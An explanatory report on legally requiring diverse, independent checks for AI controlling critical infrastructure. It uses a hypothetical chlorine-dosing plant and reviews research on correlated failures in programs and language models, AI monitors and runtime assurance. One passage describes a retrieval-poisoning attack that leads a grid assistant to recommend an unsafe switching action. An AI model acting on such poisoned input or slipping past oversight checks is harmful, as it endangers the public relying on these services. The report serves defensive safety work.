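# Mandatory diverse and independent checks on AI in critical infrastructure: the case, the law and the gap

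## What does it mean to require diverse, independent checks on AI in critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the facilities and services, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would endanger many people or disrupt society. The companies and public agencies that run it have long used statistical models and simple automation, and are now adding machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Most of these systems forecast, look for faults or advise staff, and a few adjust equipment directly. A mistake in one of them can affect the public's water or electricity supply.

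One possible safeguard is a legal duty to have an AI system's work checked by something that is separate from it and works differently. Engineers in high-reliability industries have long relied on this kind of separate review. Whether any country's law requires it for AI in infrastructure depends a good deal on what "separate" and "different" mean, and people often use the two words interchangeably.

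### A water plant with an AI system at the dosing pump

A hypothetical plant supplies drinking water to a mid-sized town. Sensors measure the flow, the temperature, the acidity and the chlorine left over after treatment. An AI system reads the sensors every minute and sets the pump that adds chlorine, without a human approving each change. Its supplier trained it on ten years of the plant's records. Too little chlorine leaves bacteria and viruses alive in the water, and far too much can make people ill.

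The utility that owns the plant worries about a bad dose, so it buys a second copy of the AI system and runs it on another server. It now has redundancy, which means that more than one system can do the same job, whether or not the systems differ. The second copy helps if the first server breaks, but not in a spring flood muddier than any in the ten years of records. Both copies have the same gap in their training, so they will compute the same low dose. This is a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several systems fail at once.

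Engineers use diversity to try to stop systems failing together, which means deliberately varying their design, data, method or supplier. At the water plant, this could mean using a short chemical formula with a fixed minimum and maximum dose, and a chlorine sensor from a different manufacturer. The formula does not depend on the old records, so a gap in them cannot affect it.

Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory calls the same idea "engineered heterogeneity". As DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, puts it, the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor, and useful redundancy is more than running the same prompt twice. He adds a warning that matters for anyone drafting a rule. Two models from different companies may still share many weaknesses, because developers train them on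 similar text with similar methods. (How often separately built systems really do fail together is a question with its own experimental record.)

The shared cause of failure can also lie far upstream. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) list what an AI system depends on: data sources, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. They note that a compromise in any of these can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. Two water plants in different cities, with different staff and owners, could get their chemical dosing wrong on the same morning after the same faulty update. Different supplier names are therefore weak evidence that two systems are diverse.

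Checks also differ in when they happen. A runtime check examines the AI system's outputs during operation and can block or replace them. The formula with its floor and ceiling is a runtime check if engineers wire it so that the pump cannot act on a dose outside the limits. An audit examines a system or organisation at a point in time, against stated criteria. An auditor might visit the plant in May, replay last year's sensor readings and compare the doses with the water-quality standard. That audit cannot stop a bad dose in November, but an auditor can find problems that a limit on each dose will miss, such as staff who have forgotten how to dose by hand. DeBardeleben similarly argues that an AI system's authority can widen slowly, in steps that each look reasonable, and that only someone who reads the whole sequence will notice.

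### Technical, managerial and financial independence

A check is independent if it is separate from what it checks in technology, management and funding. The US National Academies called independence the "most misunderstood" feature of independent software checking, and described it as the checking team's freedom to work without interference or restraint.

The usual reference is IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineering body IEEE for verification and validation, which is the work of finding out whether a system meets its requirements and serves its purpose. The current edition is IEEE (2025). An annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), sets out three kinds of independence:

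- **Technical.** The checkers took no part in developing the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. They may share a compiler or an expensive simulator with the developer, but then they have to test the shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software.
- **Managerial.** Responsibility for the check lies with an organisation separate from the developers and from the managers of the programme. The checkers choose what to examine, how and when, and report what they find without asking the developers first.
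- **Financial.** Control of the checking budget lies outside the development organisation, so that nobody there can divert the money when the schedule gets tight.

A check can easily have one of these kinds of independence and lack the others. Suppose the utility hires an outside chemist who has never seen the dosing system. She brings her own test tools and works out for herself how the plant ought to dose in a flood, which gives her technical independence. But she reports to the manager of the AI project, who wants to launch by summer, and her fee comes out of his budget. She may well find the flood error, but he can withhold her report or let her contract lapse before she has finished. A state inspector might instead have his own budget and a right to publish, but no test tools, so he borrows the AI supplier's. Nobody can stop him from reporting what he finds, but he will miss any error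 that the supplier's tests miss.

Real arrangements are mostly mixtures. IEEE graded five common ones:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
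| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not the same people | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, checking mainly that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The annex linked the classical form to the highest of four "integrity levels", for software whose errors could kill people, and said that regulations and standards generally require it at that level. The standard's grid assigns level 3 or 4 to an error that can kill, depending on how often the conditions that trigger it occur. The chlorine controller would be at level 3 or 4.

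NASA's *SWE-141* requires the agency's managers to arrange independent verification and validation for certain classes of project, including human space flight, projects that cost more than $1 billion and those with significant radioactive material. NASA funds and manages the check separately from the project, and a single NASA facility does the work. The rule lets the checkers choose their methods, so it requires independence but not diversity.

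### AI inside infrastructure, and AI as infrastructure

The phrase "critical AI infrastructure" can mean AI used in a railway, a power grid or a water plant, where the question of checking the chlorine dose arises. It can also mean the data centres, chips and models that AI services run on, which were the subject of much of the American debate in 2026.

The main text in that debate is *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), a report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It calls on the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, made up of organisations whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI: model developers, computing facilities, chip designers and manufacturers, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Under that definition, the company that trained the dosing model would be in the AI sector, while the water utility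 that runs it would stay in the water sector.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not oblige either of them to check a dose. The United States has 16 designated sectors, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes the federal role across them as leading and coordinating voluntary partnerships. According to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, a new sector would mainly gain federal services, often free, such as incident response and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official whom Johnson interviewed, expected agencies to fight over which would lead. ARI's researchers would like the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to be in charge, but GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency is moving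 away from broad sectors and towards the particular assets that attackers are most likely to target. ARI also wants Congress to let the executive set security baselines for AI infrastructure. These could have more force, but their purpose is to protect AI systems from attack, and a dosing model can get the dose wrong during a flood without being attacked.

The two readings do overlap on one point. ARI points out that a handful of providers build the models that other sectors depend on, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. For a water plant, that is a common-cause failure that originates outside the plant.

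### How operators use AI today

Most of the AI that infrastructure operators have described in public gives advice. The broadest survey of uses is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from seven countries ("operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment). The uses it lists close to the machinery are mostly predictive models that flag anomalies, forecast maintenance or recommend an action to an operator, while language models sit mostly in the office network. However, some modern controllers use small pre-trained models to control equipment, for jobs like balancing loads or keeping a process in a known safe state. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents the Texas grid operator's real-time tools as decision support that gives staff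 recommendations.

Water utilities were slow to adopt AI at first. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, published in 2023, found that 12 of 49 large US utilities had used AI in some form, and that the uses were experimental, manual or partial. By 2025 the firm Bluefield Research had documented 107 utility-led AI initiatives across five regions, according to Alexander and Edwards (2026) in *Water utilities aren’t just adopting AI. They’re setting the standard*. In one that closely resembles the invented plant, a Virginia sanitation district with 14 wastewater plants has piloted generative AI to optimise chemical dosing. Much of the rest is office work. At DC Water, the utility in Washington, nearly 70% of employees use AI tools for tasks such as repetitive administrative work, according to the American Water Works Association's *An AI series* (2026).

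Nobody seems to have counted how many AI systems in critical infrastructure advise and how many control. Austin Alexander, a vice president at Xylem, says "AI recommends. Humans decide," but his company sells to water utilities, and he is stating a principle. The trend is a little clearer. In September 2026 the US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents (software that takes actions by itself) in critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

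The line between advice and control is also less clear than it seems. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant that only makes recommendations. An attacker corrupts one of the documents the assistant draws on, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, who has too many alarms and too little time, accepts it. A law that covered only AI that directly controls equipment would exclude this case because a human formally made the decision, even though the human's approval did nothing to protect the people who rely on the grid.

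### The four conditions of a full mandate

A full mandate is a rule that (1) is legally binding, (2) covers AI in critical infrastructure, (3) requires the check to be independent and (4) requires it to be diverse. A binding rule that meets some but not all of the last three conditions is a partial mandate. A rule can meet the second condition without mentioning AI. For example, an old rule about any equipment that sets a chemical dose would also cover the dosing system, provided its wording is broad enough. If a rule requires several checks, they must differ from one another as well as from the AI system, because otherwise one shared flaw could defeat them all.

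Three invented rules for the water plant show how the test works.

Under the first rule, a utility loses its licence if it lets an AI system set a chemical dose without a second device that can block the dose. The device must use a different method from the AI system and have its own sensors. The body that runs the device must have its own technical staff, answer to neither the AI's supplier nor the utility's AI project, and have a budget that neither can cut. This rule meets all four conditions.

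Breaking the second rule can also lead to the loss of a licence. The rule requires a separate company, with its own engineers, hardware and protected funding, to run a second controller that can halt the pump. This makes the check independent, but the rule fails the fourth condition because it allows the company to train the same type of model on the same ten years of records. If it does, both controllers will set the same wrong dose in the muddy spring.

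The third rule is also binding, and it requires the formula with its floor and ceiling, so the check is diverse. But it lets the AI's supplier install the device, maintain it and adjust the limits. After a week of false alarms, the supplier can raise the ceiling to stop the complaints without the agreement of anyone outside the company, so the rule fails the third condition, independence. The second and third rules are both partial mandates, but a reader who saw only the words "mandatory second check" could mistake either for a full one.

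In their guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that operators set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, train staff to verify AI output against alternative sensors, and carry out regular audits. A utility that did all this would have a fair amount of diversity around its dosing system. But the agencies state in the disclaimer that all actions under the document are voluntary, so the guidance is not even a partial mandate.

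## Do systems built separately fail separately?

Suppose the water utility runs two dosing controllers from two suppliers, and each gets the dose wrong once in every 1,000 decisions. If their failures are statistically independent, meaning that a failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails, both will be wrong together once in a million decisions (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). At one decision a minute, a single controller errs about every 17 hours, and the two err together about once in two years. This large gain in safety from adding a second controller depends on the assumption of statistical independence. A checker with its own staff, managers and budget can still fail at the same moments as the system it checks.

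Reliability engineers have a simple correction for this, the beta-factor model. It splits each system's failures into a share β, which comes from a cause common to both systems, and a remainder that strikes each system separately. If p is the failure rate of one system, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is one tenth, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The two controllers now fail together about once a week. Almost all of the risk comes from the first term, so adding a third or fourth controller that could fail from the same cause would hardly help. Nuclear regulators have based some of their rules on this kind of common-cause failure.

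The model takes β as an input and does not explain why two systems built separately should share a tenth of their failures, or half, or none. A low figure is believable for parts that wear out, because two pump bearings seldom fail in the same minute. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on a later multi-university experiment, points out that the success of redundancy in hardware does not automatically carry over to software. Software fails because of design faults that were there from the start, rather than from wear, and experiments are needed to find out whether two programs contain faults that show up together.

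### Some inputs are hard for everyone

In 1985 David Eckhardt of NASA and his co-author Larry Lee showed how shared failures can arise even if the builders share nothing at all. They started from the observation that inputs differ in difficulty. Let x be one minute's sensor readings at the water plant, and let θ(x) be the chance that a controller gets x wrong if one picks it at random from all the controllers that competent teams might build. On a calm day θ is close to zero, and in a muddy flood it may be large. The failure rate of a single controller is the average of θ over the readings that the plant actually meets:

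$$p = E[\theta(X)]$$

Now two teams build a controller each, without talking to one another. For any particular x their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all readings gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

The last step uses the definition of variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Variance cannot be negative, so two separately built systems do worse than the independent figure unless every input is equally hard, in which case they match it.

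Suppose 1% of readings are hard, and any controller has a 10% chance of failing on a hard reading and never fails on the rest. Each controller's average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The rate at which two controllers fail together is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If their failures were independent, it would be 1 in 1,000,000, a hundred times lower. The beta-factor model also gave 1 in 10,000 with β at one tenth, although the two teams here have no supplier, code or data in common. If one controller has just failed, the reading must be a hard one, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too.

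How often two controllers fail together depends on how concentrated the difficulty is, as well as on its average. If only 0.2% of readings were hard, but each defeated half of all controllers, a single controller would still fail once in 1,000 decisions, and two would fail together once in 2,000. Someone who tested each controller alone would see the same failure rate if the same difficulty were spread more evenly, so they could not tell how often two would fail together.

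Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to systems built by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)] = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

Covariance can also be negative, in which case two systems fail together less often than independent systems would. Suppose method A is a model trained on the plant's records, and 1% of readings are hard for it, mostly those taken during floods. Method B is a chemical formula, and a different 1% are hard for it, such as readings from water of unusual acidity. Each fails on a tenth of its hard readings, as before, and on no others. If the two sets of hard readings coincided, the controllers would fail together once in 10,000 decisions. If the sets overlapped only by chance, they would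 fail together once in a million. If the sets never overlapped, the controllers would never fail together. The gain therefore comes from choosing a second method that is reliable on the readings that are hard for the first. The mathematics shows that this is possible, but not that any particular pair of methods achieves it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to a checker. The first function is the chance that a builder makes an error on x, and the second is the chance that the checker misses it. The covariance is the extra share of errors that gets past both. An AI that reviews another AI's work can share its disposition, and so overlook the mistakes that the other tends to make. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else has planted. A ratio of 1 means independence,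 and a higher ratio means shared blind spots.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1980s many engineers had high hopes for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program, all the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority output. Some advocates expected to save on testing because the vote would compensate for weaker versions. The reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, reported the first experiment designed to test this assumption.

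John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had 27 advanced students each write a program from the same specification. Nine were at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, and they were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and use a fair amount of geometry to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

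Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and some inputs caused eight versions to fail. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. In a questionnaire, the programmers had named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

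Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the student programmers had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered about four years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They quoted the objections one by one, choosing the quotations themselves, and compared the published data from the experiments. Their versions had failed on an average of 7 in 10,000 inputs, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27%, though its test cases may have been harder. In the later UCLA experiment that the critics relied on, the researchers had counted identical faults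 in the code but had not reported how often versions failed together.

Faults do not have to be identical to cause simultaneous failures. Knight and Leveson found programs that failed together because the same inputs triggered seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of their code. An inspector who compared the source code of two controllers with such faults would find no common bug and might well pass them as diverse.

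The evidence favours Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs do not fail independently. A NASA-led team that included one of their critics, John Kelly, collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion. But Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics also contains the best evidence that diversity is useful. When they grouped their versions in threes and took a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from 7 in 10,000 to 0.4 in 10,000, a factor of about 17. If failures had been independent, it would have fallen by a factor of more than 400, because a majority of three fails at a rate of roughly 3p² when each version fails at rate p. In the NASA experiment, voting in threes cut failures about thirtyfold. The second and third versions therefore made failures much rarer, but assuming independence would have badly overstated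 the benefit.

### The experiment again, with AI programmers

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. The researchers gave the original specification to five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), which ran a total of 23 models, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 48 programs on the same million random inputs.

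Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The independence model predicted that two or more programs would fail together on about 115 inputs, but Ron and colleagues counted 429. Using different languages and agents did not eliminate the overlap. Among pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions in the specification, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, as the specification required. The two circles are very different for a long, thin triangle. Another group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

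Voting again reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, Ron and colleagues found that the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They conclude that having coding agents write several versions and letting the versions vote is worthwhile in practice, and they rate their evidence for this as the strongest so far. A more cautious reading seems warranted, because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average would be about 173. Of the trios, 68% never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average and 419 at most. Voting therefore removed the scattered errors and the effect of the very poor program, but it left nearly all the failures caused by the circle error in trios where two programs had it.

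None of the programs written with Codex failed in the million-input test. A buyer who knew this beforehand would have done better with one of them than with a randomly chosen trio.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with twelve models, 224 programming problems and five languages. They calculated how much reliability a majority vote would add if failures were independent, and then how much of that gain it delivered. A vote among five programs from the same model delivered 24% of the gain, compared with 44% when the five programs came from more than one model. Changing the programming language made a small difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. Varying the model therefore helped most, but still delivered less than half of the theoretical gain.

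Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures were more alike on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed, than on ordinary inputs. Edge cases are also where a plant most needs its second controller. When the researchers read some 650 faulty programs by hand, they found that different patterns of failure often had the same root cause. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most shared one error, relying on the overall size of a grid and ignoring how its values were arranged.

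### Language models tend to pick the same wrong answer

Those experiments tested finished programs. A language model that reviews each decision as it comes up is a different kind of check, and researchers have mainly used exam-style questions to measure the errors language models share.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and those of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway. On HELM, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options,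 the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

A shared supplier explains only part of this. On HELM, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for a pair of models from the same company, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement by more than 5 points. On the other leaderboard, a shared company had a larger effect, about 7 points. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both had missed. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A utility that bought one to check the other would in effect have been using the same model twice, despite having two suppliers.

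Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the question with a measure of their own, called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The similarity measure that Goel and colleagues used is 0 for models that agree no more than expected by chance, and it rises towards 1 as their mistakes become more alike. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also registers near misses. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of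 the trend.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67%, although the two had scored 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test.

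A common answer to worries about a single AI judge is to use a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine models from seven families and asked them whether one sentence follows from another. He then used a formula from survey statistics to convert the panel into an equivalent number of independent voters. If there are k judges and the average correlation between their errors is φ, the number is

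$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 effective votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of questions. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" on ambiguous sentences may be defensible readings. But the number of effective votes stayed close to two with different prompts and with a different kind of task.

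Another test of voting comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions. When several models missed a question there, the ones that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In both studies the vote did little or nothing for accuracy compared with the best single model:

| Study | Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
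| Kohli | Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 72.0% (9 models) | 71.8% |
| Kohli | The same task (second set) | 77.7% (9 models) | 84.2% |
| Kohli | Which explanation fits a story? | 88.7% (9 models) | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Colombian law | 84.3% (15 models) | 90.5% |

These figures understate how much diversity can help a safety check. In a vote, weak models can outvote a strong one that is right, but when a check can only block a dose, a wrong dose gets through only if the check misses it too. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. A rule that stopped whenever any model disagreed would have caught most of the errors that the vote let through. It would also have stopped very often when nothing was wrong, and water plant operators start to ignore alarms when too many are false.

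The most relevant measure for a blocking check is how often every system fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair had predicted 2.3%. Testing checks two at a time can therefore understate the chance that all of them fail together. The evidence is thin, though, because the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

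Researchers disagree about whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that they do. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. The strongest of their twelve models had the most distinctive failures, and the weaker ones tended to fail together. This may be partly because weak models make the same elementary mistakes, such as choosing an algorithm too slow for large inputs, and strong ones don't. The studies also use different measures. The first two count identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the third counts failures on the same test, whatever the output. None of the three includes the most capable models of late 2026, so the direction of the trend for those models is unknown.

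### How much protection a second supplier's model buys

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closest to the situation of a utility that wants one AI to check another. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false statements and counted how often both accepted a false one, which they call false agreement. If the two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

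$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

They tested 15 openly available models from five families. In their main comparison, they used a simple classifier, known as a probe, to read each verdict from the model's internal activity rather than its written answer. With one type of probe, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula explains this, because lower accuracy in the second model can cancel the benefit of choosing a more different one.

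When failures are rare and the two rates are equal, the first term is close to zero and the formula reduces to about ρ × p. The correlation then plays the same role as β in the beta-factor model. Two controllers that each fail once in 1,000 decisions would fail together about once in 2,800 with a correlation of 0.36, and about once in 3,800 with a correlation of 0.26. A second model from the same family would therefore make an undetected failure roughly three times rarer, and one from another family roughly four times, compared with a thousand times if the failures were independent. These figures are rough, because the models in the study erred far more often than once in 1,000 and nobody knows whether their correlations hold for rare failures. The study also tested the models on questions and statements rather than on controlling physical equipment.

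The formula also helps with the dispute about better models, as two invented pairs show. In the first pair, each model errs 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.3. Both err together on 3.7% of cases, so the second model catches 63% of the first one's errors. In the second pair, each model errs 2% of the time and the correlation is 0.5. Both err together on 1% of cases, but the second model catches 49% of the first one's errors. The plant is safer with the better models, but the check contributes less to its safety. A regulator could see accidents becoming rarer and fail to notice that the second model was catching a smaller share of the first one's errors.

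False agreement varies far more between individual pairs than between family averages, ranging from 0.5% to 29% across the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested. It therefore makes more sense to measure a proposed pair than to ask who made each model. Tieman and Markou (2026) offer one way to do this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and tested how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together. If two sets of text compress better together than apart, they have structure in common. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Under a majority vote, groups of five models chosen with this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar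 ability.

Shared errors are hard to detect because an operator often doesn't know the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of them by giving two models pairs of opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventty-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In the worst case measured, 37% of the statements both models accepted were false. The method misses a more worrying kind of error, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

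A larger gain requires systems that differ in more than their supplier. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, the model they descend from, training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools, method of checking, and the standard they check against. A new vendor changes the training procedure and part of the model's ancestry, but the training data usually stay much the same.

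At the water plant, a second model, even from the same supplier, would address the particular gap that made both copies of the first one underdose if it were trained on records from another utility whose river floods every spring. A different method, such as the chemical formula, goes further because its hard cases are mostly different from the model's, so Littlewood and Miller's covariance can fall to zero or below. Ghanem similarly claims that, in software, fixed rules and formal proofs do not share a learned model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. They can still miss other faults. If the plant's only rules are a floor of 1 milligram per litre and a ceiling of 4, and a flood calls for 3, nothing stops the AI system from setting 1.5.

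Separate sensors also matter because two systems with nothing in common in their methods will fail together if they use the same wrong measurement. If mud clogs the probe that measures how cloudy the water is, the AI system and the formula will both calculate a dose for water that is clearer than the real water. A second sensor of the same make, in the same pipe, might clog at the same time. A sensor that measures something else, such as the chlorine left over after treatment, would show that the dose had been too low.

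The evidence for using different data, methods and sensors is weaker than the evidence against relying on a second supplier. Researchers have compared thousands of pairs of language models and pairs of programs, but none of these experiments paired an AI controller with a non-AI check on a physical process and counted the joint failures. The case for these differences rests on the Littlewood and Miller model and on engineering judgement about which shared causes of failure each one removes. The case is reasonable, and a utility could test it by running data from past floods through both systems and counting how often they fail together.

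Different designs do not protect against an error in the standard that all the systems follow. In both missile experiments, part of the trouble came from a difficult or unclear specification that every programmer was given. If the utility's engineers have set the chlorine target too low for a new parasite in the river, the AI system, the formula and the second sensor will all treat the same unsafe dose as correct.

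## How can a diverse check be built around an AI controller?

To build a diverse check at the water plant, an engineer has to decide what the check will measure, what happens when it detects a problem, and who can change its settings. Four designs are common, ranging from a few lines of fixed logic to a person with a test kit. A real plant would probably combine several.

### Fixed limits in simple logic

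In the simplest design, a small industrial controller sits between the AI system and the chlorine pump. Every minute the AI system sends the controller its calculated dose. The controller compares that dose with a floor of 1 milligram per litre and a ceiling of 4, replaces anything outside the range with the nearer limit, and sends the result to the pump. Its logic contains nothing learned from data and is short enough for an engineer to test every branch.

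The limits stop gross errors whatever their cause, such as a misplaced decimal point or an intruder on the AI server. They still allow an underdose that falls within the range, but the engineer can make this less likely by varying the limits with conditions, for example by raising the lower limit to 2.5 when the water is muddy.

The main technical guidance on such designs is the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes a non-AI function that calculates an acceptable range for each input and limits the AI's output to that range. The drawback, which the report also describes, is that the AI system ends up imitating the limiter if the limits are too tight, and the utility then gains nothing from buying it.

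Limits on each dose also don't account for how long a dose is sustained. The water leaving the treatment tank reflects the doses of the past hour or so. A dose of 1.2 milligrams may therefore be harmless for five minutes but unsafe if sustained for three hours, even though each dose is within the limit. For systems that respond slowly, TR 5469 therefore recommends methods from control theory that limit the state of the plant instead of each command.

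### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, monitors the state of the plant. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, runtime assurance has since extended the pattern to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

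At the water plant, the AI system is the high-performance controller. The safe controller uses the chemical formula with a generous margin, which wastes some chlorine and may affect the water's taste. The monitor reads the chlorine level where the water leaves the tank.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch away from the AI controller. Suppose the water must contain at least 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the level can fall by at most 0.01 a minute, and a corrected dose takes 30 minutes to reach the outlet. A monitor that switched at 0.5 could let the level drop to 0.2 before it recovered, so it has to switch at 0.8. If the sensor takes ten minutes to produce a reading, the trigger rises to 0.9. A plant that normally runs at 1.0 would then switch away from its AI controller on many ordinary days.

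This design catches the flood error, even though nobody programmed the monitor to recognise a flood and every dose was within the fixed limits. It misses anything its sensors do not measure, such as a parasite that survives chlorine.

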